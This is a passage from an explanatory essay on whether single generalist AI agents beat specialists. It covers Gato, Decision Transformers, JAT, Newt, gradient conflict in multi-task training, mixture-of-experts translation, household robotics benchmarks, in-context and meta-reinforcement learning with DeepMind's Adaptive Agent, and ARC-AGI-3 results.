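The second was an assembly task for the Meta-World arm. The network pretrained on all the data again performed best, with a smaller but consistent lead over the one pretrained on Meta-World data alone. Pretraining only on text and images led to worse performance than starting from random weights.

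In the third, the agent collects apples in a DMLab level. Pretraining on other DMLab levels brought the reward close to the maximum of 19, so adding data from other domains could barely improve it. Pretraining on text and images instead also helped this time, perhaps because DMLab's scenes look a little like photographs.

The fourth was the Atari game Boxing, where pretraining gave no benefit. The network that started from random weights seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones, including the one trained on other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suggest that Boxing looks too different from the other data.

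The comparison most relevant to the case for a single network is between training on all the data and training only on data from the task's own domain. Adding the other domains helped somewhat on two tasks and made no visible difference on a third. On the fourth, Boxing, nothing helped. Most of the benefit came from closely related tasks.

### Stacking blue on green

In the best-known result, Reed and colleagues taught Gato a new job on the real robot, putting a blue object on a green one. In every stacking recording used for pretraining, the arm had put a red object on a blue one, and the new job also used shapes Gato had not trained on. People steered the arm through the job 500 times with a 3D mouse, producing 2 hours and 45 minutes of recordings. After fine-tuning on these, with some simulated demonstrations mixed in, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the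 blue-on-green data succeeded 0.5% of the time, or once in 200 attempts. It would move towards the blue object and sometimes pick it up, but it almost never produced a stable stack.

Pretraining clearly helped a great deal, but the result doesn't establish that Gato's breadth was responsible. Its training data included 387,000 successful simulated stacking runs and another 15,000 by the real arm. A network pretrained only on those runs might have done as well, but the researchers compared Gato with a network that had no pretraining. The experiment does show unusually clearly how much work it took to adapt Gato. An afternoon of demonstrations and a round of fine-tuning, with no redesign, produced a success rate that would still be far too low for a factory.

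### Engineering moved upstream

The strongest objection to Gato is that it relied on recordings from specialist agents, which had to be trained first. For each Atari game, Reed and colleagues trained a separate reinforcement learning agent for 200 million steps. Over 51 games, that is about 10 billion steps before Gato's own training began. Separate agents also learned the Meta-World tasks, and an existing stacking agent supplied the robot data. Other recordings required less specialist training. BabyAI comes with a scripted bot that solves its levels, and one agent trained on 18 DMLab levels could supply recordings of many more.

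Under the break-even rule, a general system never breaks even on tasks that each need their own specialist to produce the data. The specialists alone cost Cs·n, while the general system costs C0 + (Cs + c)·n because its total includes the specialists. Those tasks still need the engineering, but at an earlier stage. A system like Gato can save money only on later tasks that need no specialist of their own, such as blue-on-green stacking.

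Imitation also limits a model to about the skill of the agents it copies, however much it trains. A later open version of Gato learned the Atari game Asterix from an agent that scored about 3,700 points, while the best agents score about 999,000.

A second objection is that Gato can use a prompt to identify which of its known tasks to do, but not to learn a new one. In principle, an agent that takes demonstrations as prompts could learn a new task from them with no change to its weights. But one stacking run lasts 20 seconds, or 400 steps, and at 134 tokens per step it takes at least 53,600 tokens, more than 50 times what Gato can attend to. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the context window was too short for an informative demonstration, so they fine-tuned Gato instead.

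Longer context windows alone didn't solve this quickly. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) tested leading models of the time with up to 512 complete demonstrations and up to a million tokens of context, on tasks including chess, Atari and controlling a simulated cheetah. The models rarely reached expert level, and more demonstrations often had little effect. *REGENT* (2024) instead used a small network that retrieves relevant moments from recorded play and uses them to choose its action. It could adapt to new Atari games from as few as 10,000 recorded steps, without fine-tuning.

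### Replies on scale

Reed and colleagues had replies to most of this, mainly that Gato was small. They had kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time, and they expected better hardware to raise that limit. When they trained versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights, the larger ones did better after the same amount of data. To close the gap between Gato and its teachers, they suggested either more capacity or offline reinforcement learning, which uses the rewards in a fixed set of recordings instead of copying every recorded action.

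Support for both suggestions came in the same month. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one transformer on 41 Atari games. Their recordings came from DQN agents at every stage of learning, from beginner to expert, and amounted to 4.1 billion steps. Simple imitation would copy the beginners too. Lee and colleagues instead trained the network to predict the return, meaning the total reward still to come, and then the action that goes with it. During play, the program picks a return R by adding a bonus to the network's own estimate:

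log P(R) + 10 · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

The bonus multiplies the odds by about 2.7 for each tenth of the scale from the lowest return to the highest. The program therefore favours high returns that are still realistic according to the network's predictions, then picks an action that fits the chosen return.

The largest version, with 200 million weights, averaged 126% of human level over the middle half of the games. The recordings averaged 101%. The 200-million-weight version also beat the equivalent imitation network in 31 of the 41 games. Performance rose steadily from 10 million weights to 200 million, as one would expect from the Gato paper, although specialists trained on single games still did best.

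Lee and colleagues also found transfer between Atari games, which Gato had not shown on Boxing. They held out five games, including Pong and Space Invaders, and fine-tuned on 1% of the recordings of each. Every pretrained network beat one trained from scratch on the same data. The from-scratch network used an older offline learning method, which makes some comparisons uneven, but pretraining helped that method too. Boxing was not among the five games, so the two results may differ because of the game, the training method or the recordings.

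Springenberg, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2024) tested the suggestion about offline learning directly, on a broader set of control tasks, in *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models*. Using recordings of mixed quality, their offline agents outperformed strong imitation agents on 132 tasks and improved with size much as language models do.

Other results make size look less important. DeepMind didn't release Gato, so Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues built an open counterpart, JAT, and published its code, data and weights (*Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, 2024). JAT is less than a sixth of Gato's size. It averaged 31.1% of expert score on Atari against Gato's 30.9%, 86.2% on BabyAI against 93.2%, and 62.8% on Meta-World against 87.0%. Gallouédec and colleagues advise great caution with these comparisons because the two projects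 used different experts. JAT also played without a demonstration in its prompt. It failed completely at some Meta-World tasks, such as basketball, possibly because it couldn't identify the task.

JAT uses its context more efficiently because each time step takes only two tokens, however large the observation is. Gallouédec and colleagues also revisited Gato's mask by adding a small term to the loss for predicting the next observation. On six tasks, this raised the score from 94.5% to 99.1% of the expert's. When the term had the same weight as the one for actions, it interfered with learning.

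### Single networks that learn by acting

Gato learned only from recordings. In more recent projects, one network practises many tasks at once. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), for example, describes ScaleZero, a single network for 26 Atari games. Compared with 26 networks that each learned one game, ScaleZero had a higher mean score but a lower median. The paper treats the higher mean as evidence that learning some games improved play on others. But a few very high scores can raise a mean, and the lower median suggests that scores on the typical game did not improve. Interference between tasks is a likely reason.

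Hansen, Su and Wang (2025), in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, trained one agent, Newt, by trial and error on 200 simulated tasks in ten domains. They considered Gato's reliance on 63 million demonstrations impractical and gave Newt only 10 to 40 per task. Newt takes written instructions, whereas Gato took a demonstration as its prompt. Newt's average normalised score was 0.438 with the instructions and 0.371 without them. It has 20 million weights, and training took 11.2 days on one consumer graphics card.

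Newt learned new tasks faster than a fresh network did. Hansen and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on 20 held-out tasks, without demonstrations. After 100,000 steps on each, it averaged 0.868, compared with 0.480 for an agent trained from scratch. This is much broader evidence of transfer than Gato's four tasks. Newt was weak on Atari, though, where it often did little better than imitation alone. Hansen and colleagues suspect that many Atari games have little in common beyond their controls, which is similar to what Reed and colleagues thought about Boxing.

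Newt's success also depended on the wording of its written instructions. In six unfamiliar pushing tasks, it succeeded 0.3% of the time with an accurate instruction. When the researchers replaced the unfamiliar object's name with "cube", a word from training, success rose to 21%. In pick-and-place tasks, the same substitution reduced success from 10.5% to zero.

Newt also only partly answers the upstream objection, because its few demonstrations came from 200 agents that each trained on a single task for 5 million steps. Together, those agents used a billion steps, ten times as many as Newt.

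Hansen and colleagues found that larger networks helped when there were many tasks, up to a point. But *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) describes a network with 16 million weights that learned sets of 9 and 14 simulated humanoid tasks with less experience than a rival with a billion weights. The smaller network needed less experience because it learned a world model.

Newt uses its world model to plan before each action. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) tested MR.Q, an agent that learns to predict what happens next but never plans with those predictions. On the same 200 tasks, MR.Q learned faster than Newt and finished with a similar score. The researchers attribute most of the benefit of world models to the internal descriptions of a situation that prediction produces, which fits the JAT result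 on predicting observations.

MR.Q was also recently tested on 28 tasks it had not been trained on. Its average score was 0.13 with no further training and 0.62 after 200,000 steps of practice on each task, compared with 0.09 and 0.55 for Newt. Newt scored lower than in the earlier test, but the tasks were different and it had trained for only a tenth as long beforehand. Neither agent could do much on most of the new tasks before practising them, and each task needed its own round of fine-tuning, with a simulator and a reward.

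## How training on many tasks helps or harms each one

Tasks that share a network also share its weights, so every update for one task changes what the network does on the others. This can help the other tasks, which researchers call positive transfer, or harm them, which they call interference or negative transfer. Practicing on 200 tasks gave Newt a head start on new ones. Interference may partly explain why a network trained only on Atari games did better at them than Gato. The effect two tasks will have on each other is hard to guess from their descriptions, but easy to calculate for a single small training step.

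### Gradients that agree or conflict

A task's gradient, g, lists how fast its loss rises as each weight increases. Training on task j moves the weights by −η·g_j, where the learning rate η is a small positive number. Over a short distance, a loss changes by roughly its slope times the distance moved, so this step changes the loss on task i by

ΔL_i ≈ −η (g_i · g_j)

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. If it is positive, training on task j also lowers the loss on task i. If it is zero, training on task j does not affect task i. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, and training on task j raises the loss on task i.

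Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradients of its two tasks are g1 = (1, 0) and g2 = (−2, 1). Their dot product is −2, so a small step of size η on task 2 alone would lower its own loss by 5η and raise the loss on task 1 by 2η. Joint training usually adds the gradients, which gives (−1, 1). The dot products of g1 and g2 with this sum are −1 and 3, so the loss on task 1 rises by η and the loss on task 2 falls by 3η. The combined loss, which joint training minimizes, falls by 2η even though task 1 gets worse. Task 2 has more influence on the sum because its gradient is more than twice as long, which may only mean that its loss is on a larger scale, much like the differing reward scales that DreamerV3 had to even out.

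One conflicting step doesn't prove lasting harm, because gradients change as the weights change, and the same weights may eventually work well for two tasks that conflict early in training. The formula also leaves out curvature, the way slopes change along the step. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), Yu, Kumar and colleagues argue that conflict is most damaging when one gradient is much larger and the curvature is high, because the task with the larger gradient then gains less than the slopes alone would indicate and the other task loses more.

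### Why some conflicts last

The simplest reason that training on several tasks can harm each one is limited capacity. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and two tasks have the losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². Separate networks could bring both losses to zero, one with w = 1 and the other with w = −1. A shared network has the lowest total loss at w = 0, where each loss is 1 and training stops because the two gradients cancel. A second weight would solve the problem, provided the network's input identified the task.

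Adding capacity doesn't help when two tasks present the same input but require different outputs. If the two tasks are equally common, the network minimizes its average loss by giving each output a probability of one half, which leaves a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on each task. Gato's prompts and Newt's written instructions were meant to remove this ambiguity.

When one task has more data than another, training moves the shared weight closer to the value that suits the larger task. If 90% of the training examples in the one-weight network come from the first task, the best shared weight moves to 0.8. The first task's loss falls to 0.04 and the second's rises to 3.24. But when the gradients agree, a task with few examples can gain the most from sharing, because it can benefit from the larger task's data.

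### Remedies and their measured effects

Yu and colleagues' remedy, gradient projection, adjusts conflicting gradients before adding them. When two gradients have a negative dot product, it subtracts from each one the component that points in the opposite direction to the other. In the two-weight example, g1 becomes (0.2, 0.4) and g2 becomes (0, 1), which add up to (0.2, 1.4). Both losses now fall, by 0.2η on task 1 and η on task 2, although the combined loss falls by 1.2η instead of 2η. On a set of 20 image-classification tasks, adding projection to an existing multi-task network raised its average accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%.

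Weighting the gradients can also improve both tasks in this example. Multiplying g1 by 2.25 before adding gives (0.25, 1), which lowers the first loss by 0.25η and the second by 0.5η. Any multiplier between 2 and 2.5 lowers both losses. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested projection and related methods on language and vision problems in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* They found that these methods did no better than ordinary training with well-chosen weights. Finding those weights usually requires trying several settings, so weighting avoids a more complex algorithm but needs more tuning.

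Developers more often adjust how much data each task contributes, which has a similar effect. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, trained very small language models on code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets, and removed the brackets from part of the training text. Each model was scored on how much more predictable valid code was to it than the same code with its brackets shuffled. The score was −0.002 when none of the training text had brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of it did, and 0.78 when all of it did. A small share of the data therefore brought nearly 60% of the benefit, which is encouraging for anyone who has to fit many tasks into one training run.

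The timing of each kind of training data matters as well as the amount. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that handles both text and images, compares three ways of mixing the two. One version trained on 10% visual data from the start, another on 20% from the halfway point, and the last on 50% for the final fifth of training, so all three saw the same total amount of visual data. The early mixture beat the late one on all six measures, including some that don't involve images. It scored 43.8 against 39.0 on visual reasoning, 45.5 against 43.1 on knowledge tested in text, and 24.8 against 24.0 on code. The comparison has no text-only model, though, so it can't show whether learning from images helped with text at all.

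Larger models address the shortage of capacity directly. Mixture-of-experts layers add capacity with less computation by dividing part of the network into many sub-networks, called experts. A small learned router sends each token to only a few experts, so conflicting tasks can use different weights, and the computation per token grows far more slowly than the number of weights. Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested this at Google in *GShard*, on translation from 100 languages into English. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

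| System | Weights | Average BLEU | Training cost (processor core-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate networks | 0.4 billion each | 30.8 | 29 |
| One ordinary shared network | 2.3 billion | 36.9 | 235.5 |
| One shared network with experts | 600 billion | 44.3 | 22 |

Shared training beat separate training by a wide margin here, and the shared model with experts also took less compute to train than the 100 specialists. Larger shared models scored higher. With 2,048 experts per expert layer, going from 12 to 36 layers raised the average score from 41.3 to 44.3. In the 12-layer version, going from 128 experts to 512 added 3.3 points, and going from 512 to 2,048 added another 1.3.

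These figures don't isolate the effect of keeping conflicting languages apart, because the network with experts had about 260 times as many weights as the ordinary one. The specialists were also fairly small, and larger ones might have done better on languages with plenty of data. Translation into English is close to an ideal case for sharing, since every task has the same output language.

### A theorem in favour of generalists

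Dalla Riva also proved a result that looks, at first, like a general argument for sharing. It concerns language models that predict the next token. Text arises from different underlying situations, such as which language the writer is using, and a model may keep two situations apart or treat them alike. If it treats them alike, the best prediction it can make is an average of the right predictions for each. The lowest loss it can reach then splits exactly into two parts:

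loss = unavoidable uncertainty + excess loss

For example, suppose two situations are equally likely, and the next word is "yes" with probability 90% in one and 10% in the other, and otherwise "no". A model that distinguishes them has an average loss of 0.325, which is the minimum possible because the next word is uncertain. A model that merges them has to predict 50% for each word, so its loss is 0.693. The excess is the difference, 0.368. In general, the excess is zero only if the best prediction is the same for the merged situations in practically every context that occurs in training.

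By the theorem, if a generalist trained on an equal mixture of several tasks has zero excess loss on the mixture, it also has zero excess loss on each task. It therefore matches every specialist on that specialist's own task, since no specialist can get below the unavoidable part of the loss. For a given way of grouping situations, the excess on the mixture is the average of the excesses on the separate tasks. None of these can be negative, so their average is zero only if they all are. Dalla Riva adds that if a specialist merges two situations that another task needs to tell apart, it will do strictly worse than the generalist on that other task.

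Real models have excess loss, which mostly removes the guarantee. By the same arithmetic, a generalist's excess on any one task can be as large as the number of tasks times its average excess. With 100 tasks and an average of 0.01, the excess could be 1.0 on one task and zero on the other 99. A specialist with an excess of 0.2 on that task would outperform the generalist there, even if it were useless at everything else.

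Dalla Riva identifies several ways a model can fall short. It may lack the capacity to distinguish all the situations it needs to. It may also distinguish them internally but fail to use the difference in its output. The theorem doesn't cover this second failure because it assumes the best possible use of whatever the model has encoded. Letting a model write out intermediate steps can reduce the second kind of error, but it can't supply a distinction that the weights don't contain.

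A preference for simple solutions could also hurt a generalist more than a specialist. Dalla Riva represents this preference as a penalty on every extra distinction, scaled by β. Splitting a group into two equally likely halves adds a penalty of β · ln 2, so the split is worthwhile only if it improves prediction by more than that. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.069. A specialist gains 0.368 by separating the two situations in the example, so it should separate them. For a generalist with 100 tasks, only one of which depends on the difference, the average gain is 0.0037, so it should merge them. A large shared model could therefore lose a detail that matters a great deal to one task and not to the others, though Dalla Riva doesn't claim that ordinary training makes exactly this trade-off.

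### One hundred household tasks

The robotics study *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (November 2026) compared one shared network with a set of more specialised ones on much harder tasks than Gato's. It used BEHAVIOR 2026, a benchmark of 100 simulated household jobs such as cooking bacon, hanging pictures and sorting vegetables. The training data was 20,000 demonstrations in which people steered the robot, lasting almost six minutes on average. Each system then attempted every job ten times.

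The shared model completed 27.2% of the attempts. A bank of models with the same design, each trained on a subset of the tasks, completed 40.6%. The bank also met more of the individual goals within each job (60% against 46%) and completed more of the 100 jobs at least once (80 against 70).

Specialisation can't explain all of this gap of 13.4 percentage points. The researchers used earlier trials to choose a saved network, or checkpoint, and execution settings for each job, whereas the shared model used one checkpoint for every job. The bank also had far more weights in total, using 25 checkpoints on the first 50 jobs alone. A fairer test would give both systems the same total size, amount of training and freedom to choose settings. Until someone runs that test, the size of the advantage from specialisation is uncertain. Specialisation probably does help, though, because in development tests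 a model trained on only 12 of the jobs also beat the shared model on those 12.

The same project produced evidence that broad training was a valuable starting point. The researchers compared different initial weights for a specialised model on those 12 jobs, running 360 attempts with each. The model succeeded 20.83% of the time when its vision and language part had first been trained to predict movements, and 39.72% when it started from a complete control model trained on all 100 jobs. The second start also supplied the part that generates movements, and some of the gain may come from extra practice on the same jobs, because the 100 included the 12. By comparison, reweighting the data towards moments when one movement gives way to the next had hardly any effect, raising success from 45.56% to 46.67%, or four more successes in 360 attempts.

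In one run, training on many jobs seemed to give a robot a skill that was missing from the demonstrations of the job it was doing. The robot dropped a boxing glove on the way to the washing machine, bent down, picked it up and finished the wash, though nobody had demonstrated how to recover from that kind of drop. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* suggests that the robot reused movements from other jobs, but the paper can't identify which ones.

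A developer can therefore combine shared and separate training by training one network on many tasks and then specialising copies of it. In the break-even rule, this reduces L, the cost of poorer quality, but raises c, the cost of adding a task, because someone has to train, store and choose between the copies.

### Mathematics, code and other subjects

Much of language models' later training covers mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the model's answers. Whether this training transfers to other subjects has therefore become a practical question. If it also makes models better at science or planning, developers can avoid building a separate checker for each, which is often the hard part.

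In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics improved little in other areas. Because the models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, some by reinforcement learning and others by imitating written solutions. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other subjects, while imitation often damaged general abilities. The likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model learns from answers it wrote itself, so its weights and behaviour change less than when it copies answers from another source. Measurements of the models' internal activity and word choice supported this explanation.

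How much transfers also depends on the subject. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six fields. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved readily when the model trained on other fields, while performance on logic puzzles, predicting the results of a process, and questions about tables improved meaningfully only with training in the same field. The paper notes that the first three fields are common in pretraining data and the other three are rare. On this account, training in mathematics mostly makes a model better at using what it learned in pretraining, and can do little for subjects that were rare there.

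Training a general model on a new task can also make it worse at others. DeepMind's game-playing agent SIMA 2, for example, scored lower on mathematics and science tests than the general model DeepMind built it from.

In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from whose training it had removed material on cyberattacks to limit misuse, while trying to keep general programming skills. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* says the company removed the material from the text used in mid-training (a stage between pretraining and the final adjustments) and from the tasks used in reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the filtered model scored 81.0% on a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, while a similar version without the safety measures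 scored 90.5%. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) puts the previous model, Kimi K3, at 33%.

The filtered version scored 81.0% and the unfiltered version 90.5%. Because the two were otherwise similar, the gap shows that training on a particular skill adds something that general training doesn't supply. The filtered model failed about twice as often, but it kept 48 points of the unfiltered version's 57.5-point gain over Kimi K3.

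Some of those 48 points probably come from transfer from ordinary programming, since finding a flaw in a program requires understanding the program. But the rise from 33% compares two generations of models, which may differ in much besides their programming practice. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so it could have kept knowledge of hacking from the earlier training. A filter may also miss relevant material. A cleaner test of transfer would start from random weights and exclude hacking from every stage of training.

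We also can't tell from the hacking score whether practice at cyberattacks helps or harms other programming. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3, but this again compares different generations. Measuring the effect would require comparing the filtered and unfiltered versions on ordinary programming.

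## Learning a new task without retraining

Newt and MR.Q could do little on most new tasks until further training changed their weights. But a network's output depends on its input as well as its weights. If θ is the weights, C is whatever is already in the context window and x is the latest question, then the output is some function f(θ, C, x). Changing C while θ stays fixed gives, in effect, a different function of x. In-context learning relies on this, and C can hold instructions, examples and a record of earlier attempts.

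### What the examples in a prompt do

Suppose someone gives a language model four complaints, each labelled "urgent" or "not urgent", and then a fifth without a label. The model continues the text with the more probable label. The four examples contain the permitted labels, the layout, the kind of text to expect, and the rule linking complaints to labels. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues tested how much the rule matters by giving language models examples with random labels. Accuracy barely fell on a range of classification tasks, so most of the benefit must have come from the other information in the examples.

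That result suits the view that examples mainly help a model work out which of the tasks it already knows the user has in mind. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues described this in 2021 as Bayesian inference:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) · P(examples | task)

Suppose pretraining has made the rule "angry complaints are urgent" nine times as probable as "complaints about safety are urgent", and each example in the prompt is three times as probable under the safety rule. The odds on the safety rule start at 1 to 9 and rise to 1 to 3 after one example, then to even, 3 to 1 and, after the fourth, 9 to 1. The model learns nothing about safety in the process. If prompts worked only this way, they could only select from a set of tasks fixed by pretraining.

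On another view, pretraining produces a network that runs a learning procedure of its own. Shivam Garg and colleagues trained transformers from scratch in 2022 on prompts made of number pairs, with a new random linear rule behind each prompt. The trained networks then predicted the outputs of unseen rules about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting a line. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how a transformer could do something of this kind. Take the rule y = w·x and start from w = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error sets w to η Σ xᵢyᵢ, so the prediction for a new x is

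η Σ (xᵢ · x) yᵢ

A simplified version of attention, the operation a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens, computes exactly this sum. It multiplies the new x by each earlier xᵢ to measure how well they match, then adds up the yᵢ weighted by those products. With the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), η = 0.2 and x = 4, the answer is 0.2 × (12 + 48) = 12, which is correct for y = 3x.

It is less certain that large language models learn new tasks from examples in ordinary text, rather than recognising tasks from their training, but they do make some use of the rule in the examples. When Jerry Wei and colleagues swapped the labels in 2023, so that favourable reviews counted as negative, large models often followed the swapped labels, while small ones mostly kept to the usual meaning. The line between learning a task and recognising one is also blurred, since a model that infers which of infinitely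 many linear rules applies is doing regression. Either way, the range of tasks a model can perform from a prompt depends on what it met in training.

### Learning from attempts

Often there are no worked examples, and an agent has to learn by trial and error. The recordings Gato was trained on were little help with this, because they came from agents that were already skilled and contained almost no examples of an agent improving.

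*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) describes a remedy. The researchers ran ordinary reinforcement learning on many separate tasks and kept the full history of each run, from the early, clumsy episodes to the later, competent ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from several episodes of history. Because the agents in the histories keep improving, an accurate prediction is an action slightly better than those in the context. On a new task, the transformer's own attempts fill the context, and its performance improves without any change to its weights. It also learned from less data than the algorithm that produced the histories. As with Gato, though, every training task first needed its own reinforcement learning run.

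### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) learned to adapt through its own practice, without recordings of other agents. The main account is *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team.

AdA acts in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that it sees in the first person. In the original version, from *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), a task combines a game, a world and any other players. The game sets a goal, such as holding a certain object, and the agent earns reward only when the goal is met. AdA's version adds production rules, each with a condition and a list of new objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. A task can hide an entire rule, one of the objects in it, or the relation that triggers it, so even a skilled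 agent has to experiment. The system can generate more than 10^40 tasks.

AdA attempts each task in a series of trials of 10 to 40 seconds. After each trial, the world returns to its starting state, but AdA keeps its memory. The memory resets only after the last trial, when the task changes. During training, the number of trials varied from one to six. An agent that remembers in the second trial what went wrong in the first earns more reward, so training favours weights that make the agent record useful facts and act on them. In this approach, called meta-reinforcement learning, slow training of the weights produces a network that learns quickly without changing them.

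Most randomly generated tasks taught AdA little because they were far too hard or far too easy. The team tried two filters. One compared AdA's score on a task with that of a player that did nothing, and kept the task only if the two scores met certain conditions. The better filter kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, which is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. Regret is low both on tasks the agent has mastered and on tasks nobody could do, so the archive fills with tasks at the edge of its ability. During training, the team mostly gave AdA tasks from the archive or tested new candidates against the archived task with the lowest regret. They measured regret only on the last trial because they wanted tasks that were still difficult after AdA had had a chance to adapt. Both filters clearly beat random selection, and the tasks grew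 more complicated as AdA improved, although neither filter selected for complexity.

The single-player AdA had 353 million weights and trained for 100 billion steps, or more than a century of play, on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion.

### One task, several trials

In Wrong Pair Disappears, one of the hand-designed held-out tasks, AdA must find out which objects to combine, and a bad choice leaves it at a dead end.

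In a typical run, AdA starts by trying out combinations of objects. If it picks the wrong pair, the two objects vanish and it can do nothing useful until the trial ends. The world then resets, with the objects back in place and AdA facing in a random direction, but the failed combination is still in its memory. It tries another pair and finds the solution. In later trials, it goes to the right objects and combines them with less wandering. Although its weights don't change across eight trials, its score in the last one is close to that of a copy of AdA that the team had fine-tuned.

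Extra trials raised the score on more than 80% of 1,000 automatically generated test tasks. A separate two-player version improved on almost 90% of its own test tasks, and over successive trials, pairs of agents began to divide the work.

The team also had people play 30 of the hand-designed tasks. Both people and AdA improved from trial to trial, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply, especially over the first few trials. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the team also plotted each group's scores relative to its own best result. This plot fairly compares how fast the two improve, which is what the paper's title refers to, but it hides any difference in how well they play. On some tasks, one group succeeded and the other failed. For example, people could solve Spacer Tool, in which one object serves as a tool for moving another, but AdA could not.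 Such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

### Size, variety and memory

Larger versions of AdA did better, and their advantage grew with the number of trials, so size helped more with adapting than with first attempts. The gains were also larger on the tasks where AdA was weakest. On logarithmic scales, score rose with size in a roughly straight line from 6 million to 265 million transformer weights. When the team accounted for the computation used, the largest network was not always the best choice.

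The variety of training tasks also mattered. The team compared a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds combined with 50,000 games) with one of 25 billion (50,000 worlds and 500,000 games). At each network size, training on the larger pool led to higher scores, and the larger network gained more. A big network could apparently overfit even to 200 million tasks. Increasing network size could also help less when the tasks were simple, such as those on flat ground, however many there were.

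Attention was essential for adapting in this world. A plain recurrent network, which compresses its past into a single running state, couldn't adapt, but adding attention over stored moments recovered most of the transformer's performance. The main version's memory reached back 1,800 steps, or four minutes, just enough for six trials of the maximum length. Longer memories improved the score even on five trials, which take at most 1,500 steps, probably because the transformer reaches its oldest memories only indirectly, through traces in later ones.

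Under the break-even rule, AdA has an enormous C0 and a tiny c, since a new XLand task takes a few minutes of play and no engineering. But c is this low only inside XLand, where the controls and the language for goals never change. Spacer Tool shows that a task can be beyond AdA's reach even when it uses the same world and body as the others. And because AdA's memory resets after each series of trials, it would have to solve Wrong Pair Disappears from scratch if it met the task again.

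### ARC-AGI-3

General language models now face a similar test in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The two earlier versions used static puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The new games are interactive. At each turn the player gets a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). Each game has several levels. According to *VISTA* (2026), the levels share mechanics and add new ones, so a player has to carry over what it has worked out.

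The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who are new to the game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula at launch, which applies to each completed level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The maximum score was 100%. A system that needed 100 actions where a person needed 10 would score 1%. Later levels counted for more, and thinking between actions did not lower the score.

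The human baseline was originally the second-best action count among ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses the median number of actions among players who finished the level, from tests on about 500 members of the public. The median is an easier target, although it leaves out everyone who gave up. If the median player took twice as many actions as the second-best, switching to the median would raise a level's score at most fourfold. That is far too little to explain the rise in scores since March, when all the leading models scored below 1%.

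The best models now score close to 100%, but the result depends heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A provider adapter uses the model developer's own software to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and summarise older material. Both setups are general, with no knowledge of the games built in. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these results from the announcement of 4 December 2026:

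| System | Setup | Score | Scaffold built for the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Provider adapter | 100% | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Provider adapter | 97.5% | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Standard | 49.8% | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Standard | 81.2% | No |
| Tufa Labs | Competition entry | 72.56% | Yes |

ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the setup. Fable's figure is far above its standard score, so it presumably comes from an adapter. The Tufa Labs result comes from a separate contest for programs that run offline, so it isn't strictly comparable. ARC Prize (2026) describes Tufa Labs' mid-year entry as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code.

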